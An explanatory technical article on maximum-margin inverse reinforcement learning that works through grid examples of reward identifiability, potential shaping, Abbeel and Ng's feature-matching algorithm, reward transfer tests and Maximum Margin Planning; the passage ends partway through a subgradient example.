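# Maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning and the transfer of learned reward features

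## What can behaviour tell us about a reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring from an agent's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives each situation a number, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Stuart Russell introduced the inverse problem in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications ranging from predicting taxi routes to flying a model helicopter, where the algorithm inferred a human pilot's preferences over 24 features of the flight.

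Maximum-margin IRL, an early family of methods, picks a reward under which the expert's behaviour outscores the alternatives by as much as possible. A designer usually supplies the features, the measured properties from which the reward is computed. Later researchers have tried to make algorithms build the features as well, partly in the hope that features learned on one task will help on another. Whether they help depends on how much behaviour can reveal about a reward.

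### A grid with a goal

A grid of six cells can introduce the vocabulary. An agent starts in A and can move up, down, left or right. If it tries to move past the outer edge, it stays where it is. Cell D is muddy, and G is the goal, where the episode ends.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | B | G (goal) |
| C | D (mud) | E |

The *environment* consists of the cells (the states), the four moves (the actions), the probability that each move leads to each cell (here always 0 or 1), the starting cell, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. It contains no reward, and adding a reward function R turns it into a *task*. Much of the literature calls a task a Markov decision process, or MDP, and the environment an "MDP without reward".

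A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *value* from a state s is the total reward it can expect to collect from there, discounted by γ for every step of delay:

V^π(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

Let γ be 0.9, and let the reward be 1 in G and 0 everywhere else. The route A→B→G then has a value of 0.9² = 0.81. The route along the bottom row takes four moves and has a value of 0.9⁴, about 0.656. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value, so the optimal policy from A goes right twice.

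IRL methods often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s). In the grid, let φ₁(s) be 1 in the goal cell and φ₂(s) be 1 in the mud, with each 0 elsewhere. The weights w = (1, 0) describe an agent that wants the goal and does not mind mud. With w = (1, −1), the agent receives a reward of 1 in the goal cell and −1 in the mud. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the features are known and only the weights are unknown. They had in mind tasks like driving, where people may struggle to say exactly how they trade off the things they care about.

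In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer knows the environment but not the reward, and watches an expert go from A to B to G, perhaps many times. Each recorded sequence of states and actions is a *demonstration*. The IRL problem is to find the reward function that best explains the demonstrations, usually on the assumption that the expert acts optimally or close to it.

Copying the expert's moves is enough to reproduce the same behaviour in the same grid, but it gives no instruction to an agent that ends up in E, which the expert never visited. An agent that knows the reward is 1 in G can plan from E and find that it should go up. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. A robot that has copied the turns can fail at an intersection the expert never used, but one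 that has learned the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through it. Arora and Doshi add that even a small change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a copied policy useless while leaving the reward unchanged. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted by Jordan Alexander in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018).

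All of this presupposes that the observer has found the right reward.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

The most basic difficulty is that a reward of 0 in every cell makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, because every policy then has value 0. In terms of weights, w = (0, 0) always satisfies the requirement that the expert do at least as well as any other policy. Ng and Russell used the term degeneracy for this problem, in which a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. They addressed it by preferring rewards that separate the expert from other policies as widely as possible, which is the idea behind the maximum-margin rule.

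Rescaling the reward does less damage, because it doesn't change which route is best. If G is worth 10 instead of 1, the short route is worth 8.1 and the long one about 6.56, so the agent still goes right. Demonstrations from an optimal expert therefore can't determine the scale, however many there are. Arora and Doshi say the same of adding a constant to every reward, which is true if the process never ends but false in this grid, where it does. If G is worth 1 and we then add 1 to every cell, A→B→G is worth 3.52, while an agent that stays in A forever collects 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

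The expert's route misses the mud at D, so the demonstrations fit w = (1, 0) and w = (1, −1) equally well. They fit any reward in D below 0.1, however negative. If the reward were above 0.1, the expert would have done better to turn down into the mud and stay there. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that an optimal agent's trajectories let the reward vary greatly, though not arbitrarily, in states the agent could reach but does not visit.

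*Potential shaping* is harder to spot because it can change the reward everywhere, including along the expert's own route. It uses a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to each state and is 0 where the episode ends. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment. Shaping preserves the optimal policy because the added terms cancel. One step adds γΦ(s′), and the next step, which starts from s′ and counts for γ times as much, subtracts it. Over a whole route only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every policy that starts in s₀.

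Designers sometimes shape a reward to give a learner hints along the way, and Ng and colleagues describe potentials based on the distance to a goal. In the grid, let Φ(s) be minus the number of moves from s to G, so that Φ(A) = −2, Φ(B) = −1, Φ(C) = −3 and Φ(G) = 0. Moving from A to B used to earn nothing and now earns 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.1. Moving from A down to C now earns 0.9 × (−3) − (−2) = −0.7. With w = (1, 0) as the original reward, three ways of behaving compare as follows.

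| Behaviour from A | Original rewards | Original value | Shaped rewards | Shaped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B→G | 0, 0, 1 | 0.810 | 1.1, 1.0, 1 | 2.810 |
| A→C→D→E→G | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.656 | −0.7, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 1 | 2.656 |
| Stay in A for ever | 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, … | 2.000 |

Every value has gone up by 2, which is −Φ(A). An optimal agent behaves identically under the original and shaped rewards, even though they look like different sets of preferences.

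None of this does any harm as long as the grid stays the same. But if someone puts a wall between A and B, going right from A leaves the agent in A, and the only way to the goal is through the mud. With w = (1, 0), this long route is worth 0.656, so the agent should go down and take it. With w = (1, −1), the mud lowers the route's value by 0.81, to about −0.15, so the agent should stay where it is. Both rewards fit every demonstration equally well, but they now lead to different actions, and the old demonstrations can't show which reward is right.

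Whether the shaped reward still works in the walled grid depends on how the observer wrote it down. If the bonus depends on the cell where the agent actually lands, the cancellation still works. Pushing against the wall earns 0.2 a step, or 2 in total, while the long route earns 2.656, so the agent goes round. But many learned rewards have one entry for each state and action and ignore the next state. An observer who fitted such a table in the open grid would have entered 1.1 for "right in A", because right used to lead to B. The table was faultless there, but in the walled grid an agent can collect 1.1 a step by pressing right in A for ever, for a total of 11, so it walks into the wall.

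*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that IRL algorithms generally have difficulty distinguishing the true reward from one that the environment's dynamics have shaped, and that the shaped reward may stop producing optimal behaviour once the dynamics change. Skalse and colleagues prove the more pessimistic result that, if rewards may depend on the next state, the learned reward can be almost anything wherever the transitions differ.

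### Reusing what an algorithm has learned

*Environment transfer* means using an inferred reward unchanged in an environment with a different layout or different transitions, for example by moving a reward from the open grid to the walled one. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more practical example, in which drivers demonstrate on a closed test track and the learned controller has to work on city streets.

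*Feature transfer* means keeping learned features fixed and inferring only new weights for a task with a different reward. Suppose an algorithm has learned, from camera images of the grid, one detector for the goal and one for mud. If the next task is to fetch clay for a potter, the agent should head for D, and the right weights are (0, 1). Because the detectors are already learned, only enough new demonstrations to determine the two weights are needed. But if the second detector responds to anything brown, no choice of weights will correct that error.

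The *retraining test* uses the original environment. The experimenter freezes the learned reward, trains a new agent on it from scratch, and checks whether that agent shows the demonstrated behaviour, such as going right twice in the open grid. This check is useful because many algorithms train an agent and a reward together, and the agent can end up behaving well even though the finished reward would mislead a new agent.

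McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found such cases in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They used a related method that learns the reward from comparisons between pairs of behaviour clips instead of from demonstrations, with a simulated person making the comparisons. One of their environments has two rooms with a small doorway between them, and the true reward is for staying in the inner room. The original agent mostly stayed there, so the data contained little about the outer room, and the reward network wrongly assigned high rewards there. Some fresh agents did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse and received almost no reward. Averaging five reward networks removed the failures in that environment. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, training the original agent more between rounds of comparisons improved its own running but made the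 fresh agents worse. The researchers suspect that the clips had become too uniformly good, so the learned reward gave little guidance to an untrained agent.

These were small experiments with simple true rewards, and later results are more mixed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that rewards corrected through feedback generally still worked when new agents were trained on them from new random seeds. In a simulated glucose-monitoring task, though, performance got worse when the new agent trained for many more steps than the correction process had used.

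A reward can pass one of these tests and fail another. The state-action table from the open grid passes the retraining test, since any competent new agent trained on it there moves right twice, but it fails environment transfer as soon as the grid has a wall. A reward can also pass environment transfer and fail retraining. If a learned reward wrongly assigns 2 to cell E, and a new layout happens to seal E off, an agent in the new layout goes straight to the goal, but a new agent trained in the original grid goes to E and stays there.

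Even success in one new environment may be luck. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward network on a gridworld where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block, which it then covers. By feeding the network hand-made inputs, they found that it had learned something closer to "1 if no goal block is visible, otherwise 0". In a grid with two goal blocks, where one stays visible after the agent reaches the other, the network's outputs were badly wrong, but agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also imagined a grid containing an object that deletes every goal block when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and earn a true return of 0.

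Feature transfer can also succeed where environment transfer fails, and vice versa. A reward whose only feature is "in the goal cell" can be right in every layout of the grid, provided the expert really is indifferent to mud, but it is no use for fetching clay because it has no feature that detects mud. Or the goal and mud detectors may both be exactly right while the weight inferred for mud from A→B→G is wrong. The potter's agent can then use the features with new weights, but an agent that reuses the whole reward goes wrong as soon as the wall is up.

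## How does the maximum-margin method choose a reward?

The maximum-margin rule does not specify how to measure the distance between the expert and the alternatives. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell first worked out which rewards make the expert's policy optimal, then measured the distance one action at a time. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng measured it between whole policies, which lets an observer work from a few demonstrations.

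### Gaps between actions

Suppose the observer knows the expert's move in every cell of the grid, which is right in A and B and up in C, D and E. To keep the algebra short, call the expert's move "action 1" in every cell, whichever direction it points. Let R be a column of rewards, one per state, and V the column of state values under the expert's policy. The matrix P₁ has one row per state, listing the probability of each next state after action 1, and Pₐ is the corresponding matrix for another action a.

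A state's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next:

V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inverse always exists when γ is below 1.

The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no change of move in any state would improve it. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, starts from this requirement, which amounts to R + γP₁V ≥ R + γPₐV in every state. The reward depends on the state and not on the move, so R cancels, and we can divide by γ. This leaves P₁V ≥ PₐV, and substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

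(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than 1.

So the expert's move must lead somewhere at least as valuable as any other move does. Everything to the left of R comes from the transitions and the expert's policy, which the observer knows, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards.

With a reward of 1 in G and 0 elsewhere, the grid satisfies all of them:

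| Cell | Expert's move leads to | Best other move leads to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, worth 0.90 | A again, worth 0.81 | 0.09 |
| B | G, worth 1.00 | B again, worth 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C | A, worth 0.81 | D, worth 0.81 | 0 |
| D | B, worth 0.90 | E, worth 0.90 | 0 |
| E | G, worth 1.00 | E again, worth 0.90 | 0.10 |

The all-zero reward also satisfies these conditions, with every gap equal to 0. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal in tasks with a fixed number of steps, where rewards may depend on the action. Each such reward adds a shaping term from any potential to a penalty of 0 or more on each move the expert doesn't make. If all the penalties are above 0, the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

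Ng and Russell pick one solution with a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard software solves quickly. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it in this form:

maximise Σₛ minₐ [(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R](s) − λ‖R‖₁

subject to (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every a other than 1, and |R(s)| ≤ R_max for every s.

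The sum adds up the last column of the table, which gives the gap between the expert's move and the second-best move in each state. The term ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute rewards, and λ sets how heavily the program penalises it. The penalty pushes most rewards to exactly 0, and, according to The Gradient, a larger λ gives a simpler reward. The inequalities keep the expert optimal. Doubling every reward doubles the objective, so without the cap R_max the program could increase a positive objective without limit.

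In the table, the gaps add up to 0.29 and the absolute rewards add up to 1, so the objective is 0.29 − λ. If λ is above 0.29, this reward scores worse than the all-zero reward. Too large a penalty can therefore bring back the all-zero solution that the program was meant to avoid.

The objective also favors a negative reward for mud. If we lower the reward in D from 0 to −0.081 and leave the rest alone, going right from C becomes less attractive than going up, and the gap in C rises from 0 to 0.081. The penalty rises by only 0.081λ, so the change improves the objective for any λ below 1. But an expert who doesn't mind mud, and who happens to go up from C because both routes are equally short, would behave in exactly the same way, so the method can mistake an arbitrary choice for a dislike of mud.

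Komanduru and Honorio found a more practical weakness in Ng and Russell's program, which usually failed when they estimated the transition probabilities from samples. They generated 30 random environments with five states and five actions, and 30 with seven of each. They then fitted a reward using the estimates and checked whether the expert's policy was optimal under that reward and the true transitions. A variant that looks for the smallest reward with every gap at least 1 passed this check almost every time once it had enough samples. A likely reason is that the original program accepts gaps of exactly 0, which a small error in the estimated transitions can turn negative. It also adds the gaps up, so a wide gap in one state can make up for a gap of 0 in another. The test favoured the variant because the researchers only used environments in which some reward makes every gap positive. They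 also set γ to 0.1, so rewards beyond the next step counted for little.

The program needs a table of rewards and the expert's complete policy, which are hard to provide outside a small grid. For large or continuous state spaces, Ng and Russell write the reward as a weighted sum of features. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), this version checks the inequalities only at sampled states, and it penalises violations instead of forbidding them because there may be no weights that satisfy every inequality. A third version works from recorded trajectories and estimates policy values by simulation. The slides describe it as "not very practical/efficient but still important first step".

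### Comparing whole policies

Abbeel and Ng avoid the need for a complete policy by summarising each policy in a few numbers. If R(s) = w·φ(s), the weights can move outside the expected sum:

value of π = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π).

The vector μ(π) contains the *feature expectations* of π, the expected discounted total of each feature. In the grid, with one feature for the goal and one for mud, the route A→B→G has μ = (0.81, 0), and the route through the mud has μ = (0.656, 0.81). The dot product of the muddy route's μ with w = (1, −1) is about −0.15, the value given earlier for that route.

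The observer can estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations. This doesn't require knowing what the expert would do in cells the expert never visits.

Choosing between policies at random also averages their feature expectations. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin once, before it starts, and follows policy 1 or policy 2 for the whole run. Its feature expectations are halfway between those of the two policies. By changing the odds and adding more policies, an agent can reach any weighted average of the policies' feature expectations.

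The algorithm builds up a list of policies and compares the expert with all of them:

1. Start the list with any policy and compute its feature expectations, μ₀.
2. Find the weights w, with length at most 1, that make the smallest gap w·(μ_E − μ_j) over the policies in the list as large as possible. Call this gap t.
3. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Find the best policy under the reward w·φ(s), add it and its feature expectations to the list, and return to step 2.

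Step 2 chooses a reward under which the expert beats every policy on the list by at least t. Step 4 looks for a policy that does well under that reward, and adding this policy to the list makes the next reward harder to find. The limit on the length of w bounds the reward, as R_max did before. Because the limit uses Euclidean length, step 2 is a quadratic program rather than a linear one.

Abbeel and Ng point out that step 2 is the problem a *support vector machine* solves. This classifier separates two groups of points with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. Here the expert's μ_E is the only point in one group, and the policies on the list make up the other. The reward weights w are perpendicular to the boundary, so existing support vector machine software can carry out the step. Later methods require a wider margin over policies that differ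 more from the expert.

The largest possible t also equals the distance from μ_E to the nearest mixture of policies on the list. Stopping when t is small is therefore sensible, because some mixture then has almost the same feature expectations as the expert. The designer can find that mixture by solving one more quadratic program, or test the individual policies by hand and pick one that behaves acceptably.

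### A reward that the algorithm never uses

A small example shows how the method can work without finding the right reward. Suppose there are two features, unrelated to the grid cells, and two useful behaviours with feature expectations A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 0.9). The algorithm starts from a policy that collects nothing, with feature expectations (0, 0), and the expert's feature expectations are μ_E = (0.5, 0.45).

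| Pass | On the list | Weights w | Margin t | Best behaviour under w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | (0.743, 0.669) | 0.673 | A, worth 0.743 (B is worth 0.602) |
| 2 | start, A | (0, 1) | 0.450 | B, worth 0.9 (A is worth 0) |
| 3 | start, A, B | none needed | 0 | stop |

On the first pass, the best w points from (0, 0) to the expert. Once A is on the list, w has to separate the expert from both (0, 0) and (1, 0). The expert is halfway between them on the first feature, so any weight on that feature would increase the margin over one and reduce the margin over the other. All the weight goes on the second feature instead. After B joins the list, an equal mixture of A and B has feature expectations (0.5, 0.45), exactly the expert's, so the margin is zero.

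The expert isn't optimal under either reward in the table. A earns more than the expert under the first (0.743 versus 0.673), and B earns more under the second (0.9 versus 0.45).

A reward that makes the expert optimal must satisfy w·(μ_E − μ) ≥ 0 for every achievable μ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) calls the set of such rewards the normal cone at the expert's point, although it uses how often a policy visits each state and action instead of features. In the example, the expert sits on the straight edge between A and B, so the only direction that works is perpendicular to that edge, (0.669, 0.743). With this reward, A, B and the expert are all worth 0.669.

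On the third pass, the weights (0.669, 0.743) achieve the best possible margin, which is 0, but so do the weights (0, 0), and the algorithm stops without planning with either. The last reward it used was (0, 1), and a new agent trained on that reward in the retraining test would always do B. No reward built from these two features would reliably pass the test, because even the correct one leaves a new agent free to choose A, B or any mixture of the two.

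Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler *projection* variant that needs no quadratic program. It keeps a single mixture, μ̄, instead of the whole list, and uses w = μ_E − μ̄, the direction from the mixture to the expert. After finding the best policy under w, it moves μ̄ along the line towards that policy and stops at the point closest to the expert.

In the example, the projection variant also chooses A and then B, but it doesn't finish there. After A, its mixture is at (0.5, 0). The line from there to B doesn't pass through the expert, and its closest point, (0.309, 0.344), is 0.219 away. The third choice is A again, which reduces the distance to 0.180. The gap remains because the mixture still gives weight to the useless starting policy, 31% after the second step and 26% after the third, and this weight falls slowly.

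Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* that the projection variant is a case of the Frank-Wolfe method, a general way to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function over a region with corners. The corners here are the feature expectations of policies that always make the same move in the same state. There can be a huge number of these policies. Even the little grid, with four possible moves in each of five cells, has 1,024. Frank-Wolfe doesn't have to list them all because it needs only the best corner in a given direction, which ordinary planning can find. They also added "away steps", which take weight directly off policies that no longer help, like the starting policy in the example. In their experiments, this version outperformed Abbeel and Ng's.

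### Why matching features is enough

The algorithm can afford to miss the true reward because its guarantee is about performance. Suppose the true reward is w*·φ(s), with w* of length at most 1, and the algorithm returns a policy π whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's. The difference between their true values is then

|w*·μ_E − w*·μ(π)| = |w*·(μ_E − μ(π))| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε.

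The first inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, under which a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The argument does not depend on which w* is the true one, so a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations is about as good as the expert under every reward built from those features, including the unknown true reward.

Abbeel and Ng write that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly", and that the guarantee depends only on matching feature expectations. Zahavy and colleagues treat finding a policy and finding a reward as separate problems. The goal of *apprenticeship learning* is a policy that does about as well as the expert under every allowed w, while the goal of IRL is a single w under which no policy does noticeably better than the expert. In the example, the equal mixture of A and B solves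 the first problem, but neither reward in the table solves the second.

The guarantee also depends on whether the features can express the true reward. If they can't express it fully, Abbeel and Ng show that the policy can fall further behind the expert, by an amount at most proportional to the largest error in approximating the reward at any state. The guarantee covers only the environment in which the algorithm computed μ(π), since a new layout changes the feature expectations of every policy.

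Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions of the algorithm stop after a number of passes that grows no faster than

k/((1−γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1−γ)ε)),

where k is the number of features. The proof shows that, as long as the distance to the expert is above ε, each pass shrinks it by at least a fixed factor slightly below 1. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, although planning in step 4 takes longer when there are more of them. Zahavy and colleagues report that a later algorithm by Syed and Schapire needs fewer passes by roughly a factor of k, but still in proportion to 1/ε², so a tolerance ten times tighter means about a hundred times as many. With away steps the number of passes grows only with log(1/ε), and each tenfold tightening adds a fixed number.

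The observer also has to estimate μ_E from demonstrations. For a policy within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. Take the grid, with two features and γ = 0.9, and ask for ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence. The formula gives about 175,000 demonstrations of an expert who does the same thing every time. It has to cover the most erratic expert possible, so it says little about how many demonstrations an ordinary problem needs.

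### A large grid and a simulated motorway

Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The agent could try to move in four directions, but 30% of the time the action failed and the agent moved at random. They divided the grid into 64 square regions and gave the algorithm one feature per region, equal to 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a positive reward. The discount factor γ was 0.99.

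They first gave both versions the expert's exact feature expectations and compared them over 40 runs. Both approached the expert at similar speeds within 30 passes. The projection version was slightly faster, so its slow finish in the small example isn't typical.

A second experiment compared the algorithm with three ways of copying the expert, using between 1 and 100,000 demonstrations. The first method repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert, and otherwise moved at random. The other two learned a single rule for each region, either the expert's most common action there or a random choice in the same proportions as the expert's. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance with only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the first copying method needed. The region rules never reached that level, because a good policy needs different moves in different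 parts of a region. When the algorithm was given the regions that carried rewards, but not the size of the rewards, it needed even fewer demonstrations.

The comparison favored IRL in three ways. The features could express the true reward exactly. The algorithm could plan with the true transition probabilities, which the copying methods didn't use. And the researchers scored the best policy in the set that the algorithm returned, which someone without the true reward would have had to identify another way. Still, the result supports the argument for learning rewards, which is that 64 weights are much easier to learn than a separate move for each of 16,384 cells.

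Abbeel and Ng's other test used a driving simulator. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Since it couldn't slow down, it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. Five features recorded which lane or verge the car was in, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The algorithm ran for 30 passes per style, and the researchers chose a policy by inspection.

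The driving styles were deliberately varied. The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all, and then preferred the right lane to the middle and the middle to the left. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. Two drivers kept to the right; one swerved off the road to avoid cars, and the other drove off the road and came back to hit them. The last driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The table gives the learned weights and the feature expectations, which are scaled so that the values for the lanes and verges add up to about 1.

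| Style | Collisions, expert / learned | Collision weight | Right lane, expert / learned | Right-lane weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | −0.077 | 0.598 / 0.604 | 0.032 |
| Nasty | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.234 | 0.470 / 0.576 | 0.058 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | −0.106 | 0.706 / 0.745 | 0.093 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0.108 | 0.291 / 0.267 | 0.059 |
| Middle lane | 0.060 / 0.054 | 0.009 | 0.000 / 0.000 | −0.510 |

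Abbeel and Ng report that the algorithm qualitatively reproduced every driving style. Nobody had specified a true reward for any style, so they couldn't measure performance against one. They repeat that their theory guarantees nothing about the learned weights, but say the weights generally make intuitive sense. The collision weights, for example, are negative for the two careful drivers, clearly positive for the two who aim at other cars, and close to 0 for the one who ignores other cars.

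The learned weights don't capture some of the finer preferences, though. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left, but the weights for those lanes are nearly equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. As a description of what the driver wanted, the weights are right about collisions but partly wrong about lanes.

### The reward as a classifier

In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes the output of step 2 as a classifier that separates the expert from every policy the learner has tried so far. Step 4 then searches for a policy that this classifier classifies as the expert. Abbeel and Ng call the same output a reward function. Christiano thinks both names are reasonable, but prefers "classifier" because it has fewer associations.

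This reading explains why the algorithm keeps its old policies. Christiano describes the procedure as a game in which the classifier wins if it can tell the learner from the expert, and the learner wins if it can't. If each new classifier only had to separate the expert from the learner's latest policy, the game could cycle. In the A/B example, a classifier trained only against A might reward the second feature, and the learner would switch to B. The next classifier, trained only against B, might reward the first feature and send the learner back to A. The algorithm prevents this by training each classifier to separate the expert from all the earlier policies at once.

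The method can fail when the learner can't match the expert. Christiano imagines a video game in which a human player sometimes collects a star that the learner can't reach. The classifier that distinguishes the two may learn the rule that whoever collects a star is human. An agent trained on this rule could score very few points, even if it was capable of scoring as well as the human.

For example, suppose the features are points and stars, the human is at (1, 1), and the learner can reach any values between (0, 0) and (1, 0). Starting from (0, 0), the algorithm first finds the policy at (1, 0), which scores as many points as the human. Only the star still differs, so the next weights are (0, 1), under which every policy the learner can reach is worth 0. The margin stays at 1, so the algorithm never reaches its stopping rule. A designer who asks for the nearest mixture still gets the policy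 at (1, 0), which plays well, but one who trains a new agent on the latest reward gets an agent with no reason to score points.

Christiano proposes that the human inspect what the classifier has learned and change the demonstrations. If the classifier distinguishes the human's play from the learner's by the stars collected, the human stops collecting them, plays for points in ways the learner can also use, and retrains the classifier. For a linear classifier, reading the weights may be enough to see what it has learned. He expects the general problem to be much harder, since a human may struggle to play like a machine.

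He also observes that Abbeel and Ng's method imitates the expert directly, even though it uses reinforcement learning. He argues that it will never outperform the expert and will copy every quirk that the features can measure. This is true of the final mixture, to within ε, but not of every policy on the list. Abbeel and Ng don't require the expert to be optimal, so suppose that only the first feature matters in the A/B example. The expert and the equal mixture then each get a reward of 0.5, while A alone gets 1. A designer who tested each policy could choose A and do twice as well as the expert, but would already have to know that only the first feature matters.

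## How does it learn from many environments and imperfect experts?

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm compares the expert with other policies in a single environment. A robot that has to cross open country needs demonstrations from many places, but feature expectations from different places can't meaningfully be averaged, because they depend on the layout as well as on the driver. A driver with the same preferences on two maps may cover 400 metres of road on one and 900 on the other, and the average of 650 describes neither trip. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, kept the maps separate and shared only the reward weights. Their method (MMP) also lets the required margin vary between alternatives and allows for experts who make mistakes.

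### A margin that grows with the difference

Each training example consists of a map, the features of every cell on it, and the expert's route πᵢ. The start and goal can change from map to map. A loss function Lᵢ(π) measures how far another route π departs from the expert's. For path planning, a natural choice is the number of cells on π that the expert did not visit. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results after smoothing this count so that cells close to the expert's route add less to the loss.

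MMP looks for one weight vector w under which, on every map, the expert's route beats each alternative by at least that alternative's loss:

w·μᵢ(πᵢ) ≥ w·μᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(π) for every map i and every route π.

Here μᵢ(π) denotes the feature expectations of π on map i. The required margin is 1 over a route that strays into one wrong cell and 40 over a route that spends 40 cells in a field. Abbeel and Ng's step 2 instead uses the same margin over every policy on the list.

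Often no w can satisfy all these inequalities. MMP therefore gives each map a *slack* ζᵢ, a number added to the expert's side of the inequality, and charges a penalty for it. The smallest slack that repairs map i is the amount by which the expert falls short of the best rival once the rival has received its loss as a bonus. Substituting this amount for the slack gives the objective to minimise:

c(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ βᵢ (maxπ [w·μᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(π)] − w·μᵢ(πᵢ))^q.

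The sum runs over the n maps. The exponent q is 1 or 2, and the constants βᵢ can stop long routes from dominating short ones. The first term is a regulariser that keeps the weights small, and λ sets its strength. Abbeel and Ng capped the length of w and made the margin as wide as possible. MMP instead uses the loss to fix the margin and the regulariser to shrink w, which also favours a wide separation relative to the size of the weights.

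### Planning with a bonus for differing

The maximum in the objective covers every possible route, and there are too many to list. But the loss adds up cell by cell, so the expression in square brackets is the value of a route under a modified reward, in which each cell off the expert's route earns a bonus. An ordinary planner can find the best route under that reward in one run. This step, called *loss-augmented planning*, returns the alternative that most violates the required margin.

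Standard software could also solve the whole problem as a quadratic program, with a constraint for every state-action pair on every map. Ratliff and colleagues preferred repeated planning because fast route planners such as A* can handle maps that are too large for the quadratic program.

The objective is convex but has kinks at the weights where one rival route overtakes another, so it has no gradient there. A *subgradient*, the slope of any straight line or plane that touches the function and never rises above it, serves instead. With q = 1, it is

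g = λw + (1/n) Σᵢ βᵢ [μᵢ(πᵢ*) − μᵢ(πᵢ)],

where πᵢ* is the route that loss-augmented planning returned. The update w ← w − αg, with step size α, raises the weight of whatever the expert's route contains more of and lowers the weight of whatever the rival contains more of.

Suppose there is one map with two routes to the goal. The expert drives along 5 road cells, while a shortcut crosses 3 grass cells and has a loss of 3. The features count road cells and grass cells, so the routes' totals are (5, 0) and (0, 3). The weights start at w = (−1, −1), so every cell has a reward of −1. The step size is 0.08, and the example ignores discounting and the regulariser.

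| | Weights (road, grass) | Expert's route | Shortcut | Shortcut plus loss | Expert's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−1, −1) | −5.0 | −3.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| After update 1 | (−0.6, −1.24) | −3.0 | −3.72 | −0.72 | 2.28 |
| After update 2 | (−0.2, −1.48) | −1.0 | −4.44 | −1.44 | none |

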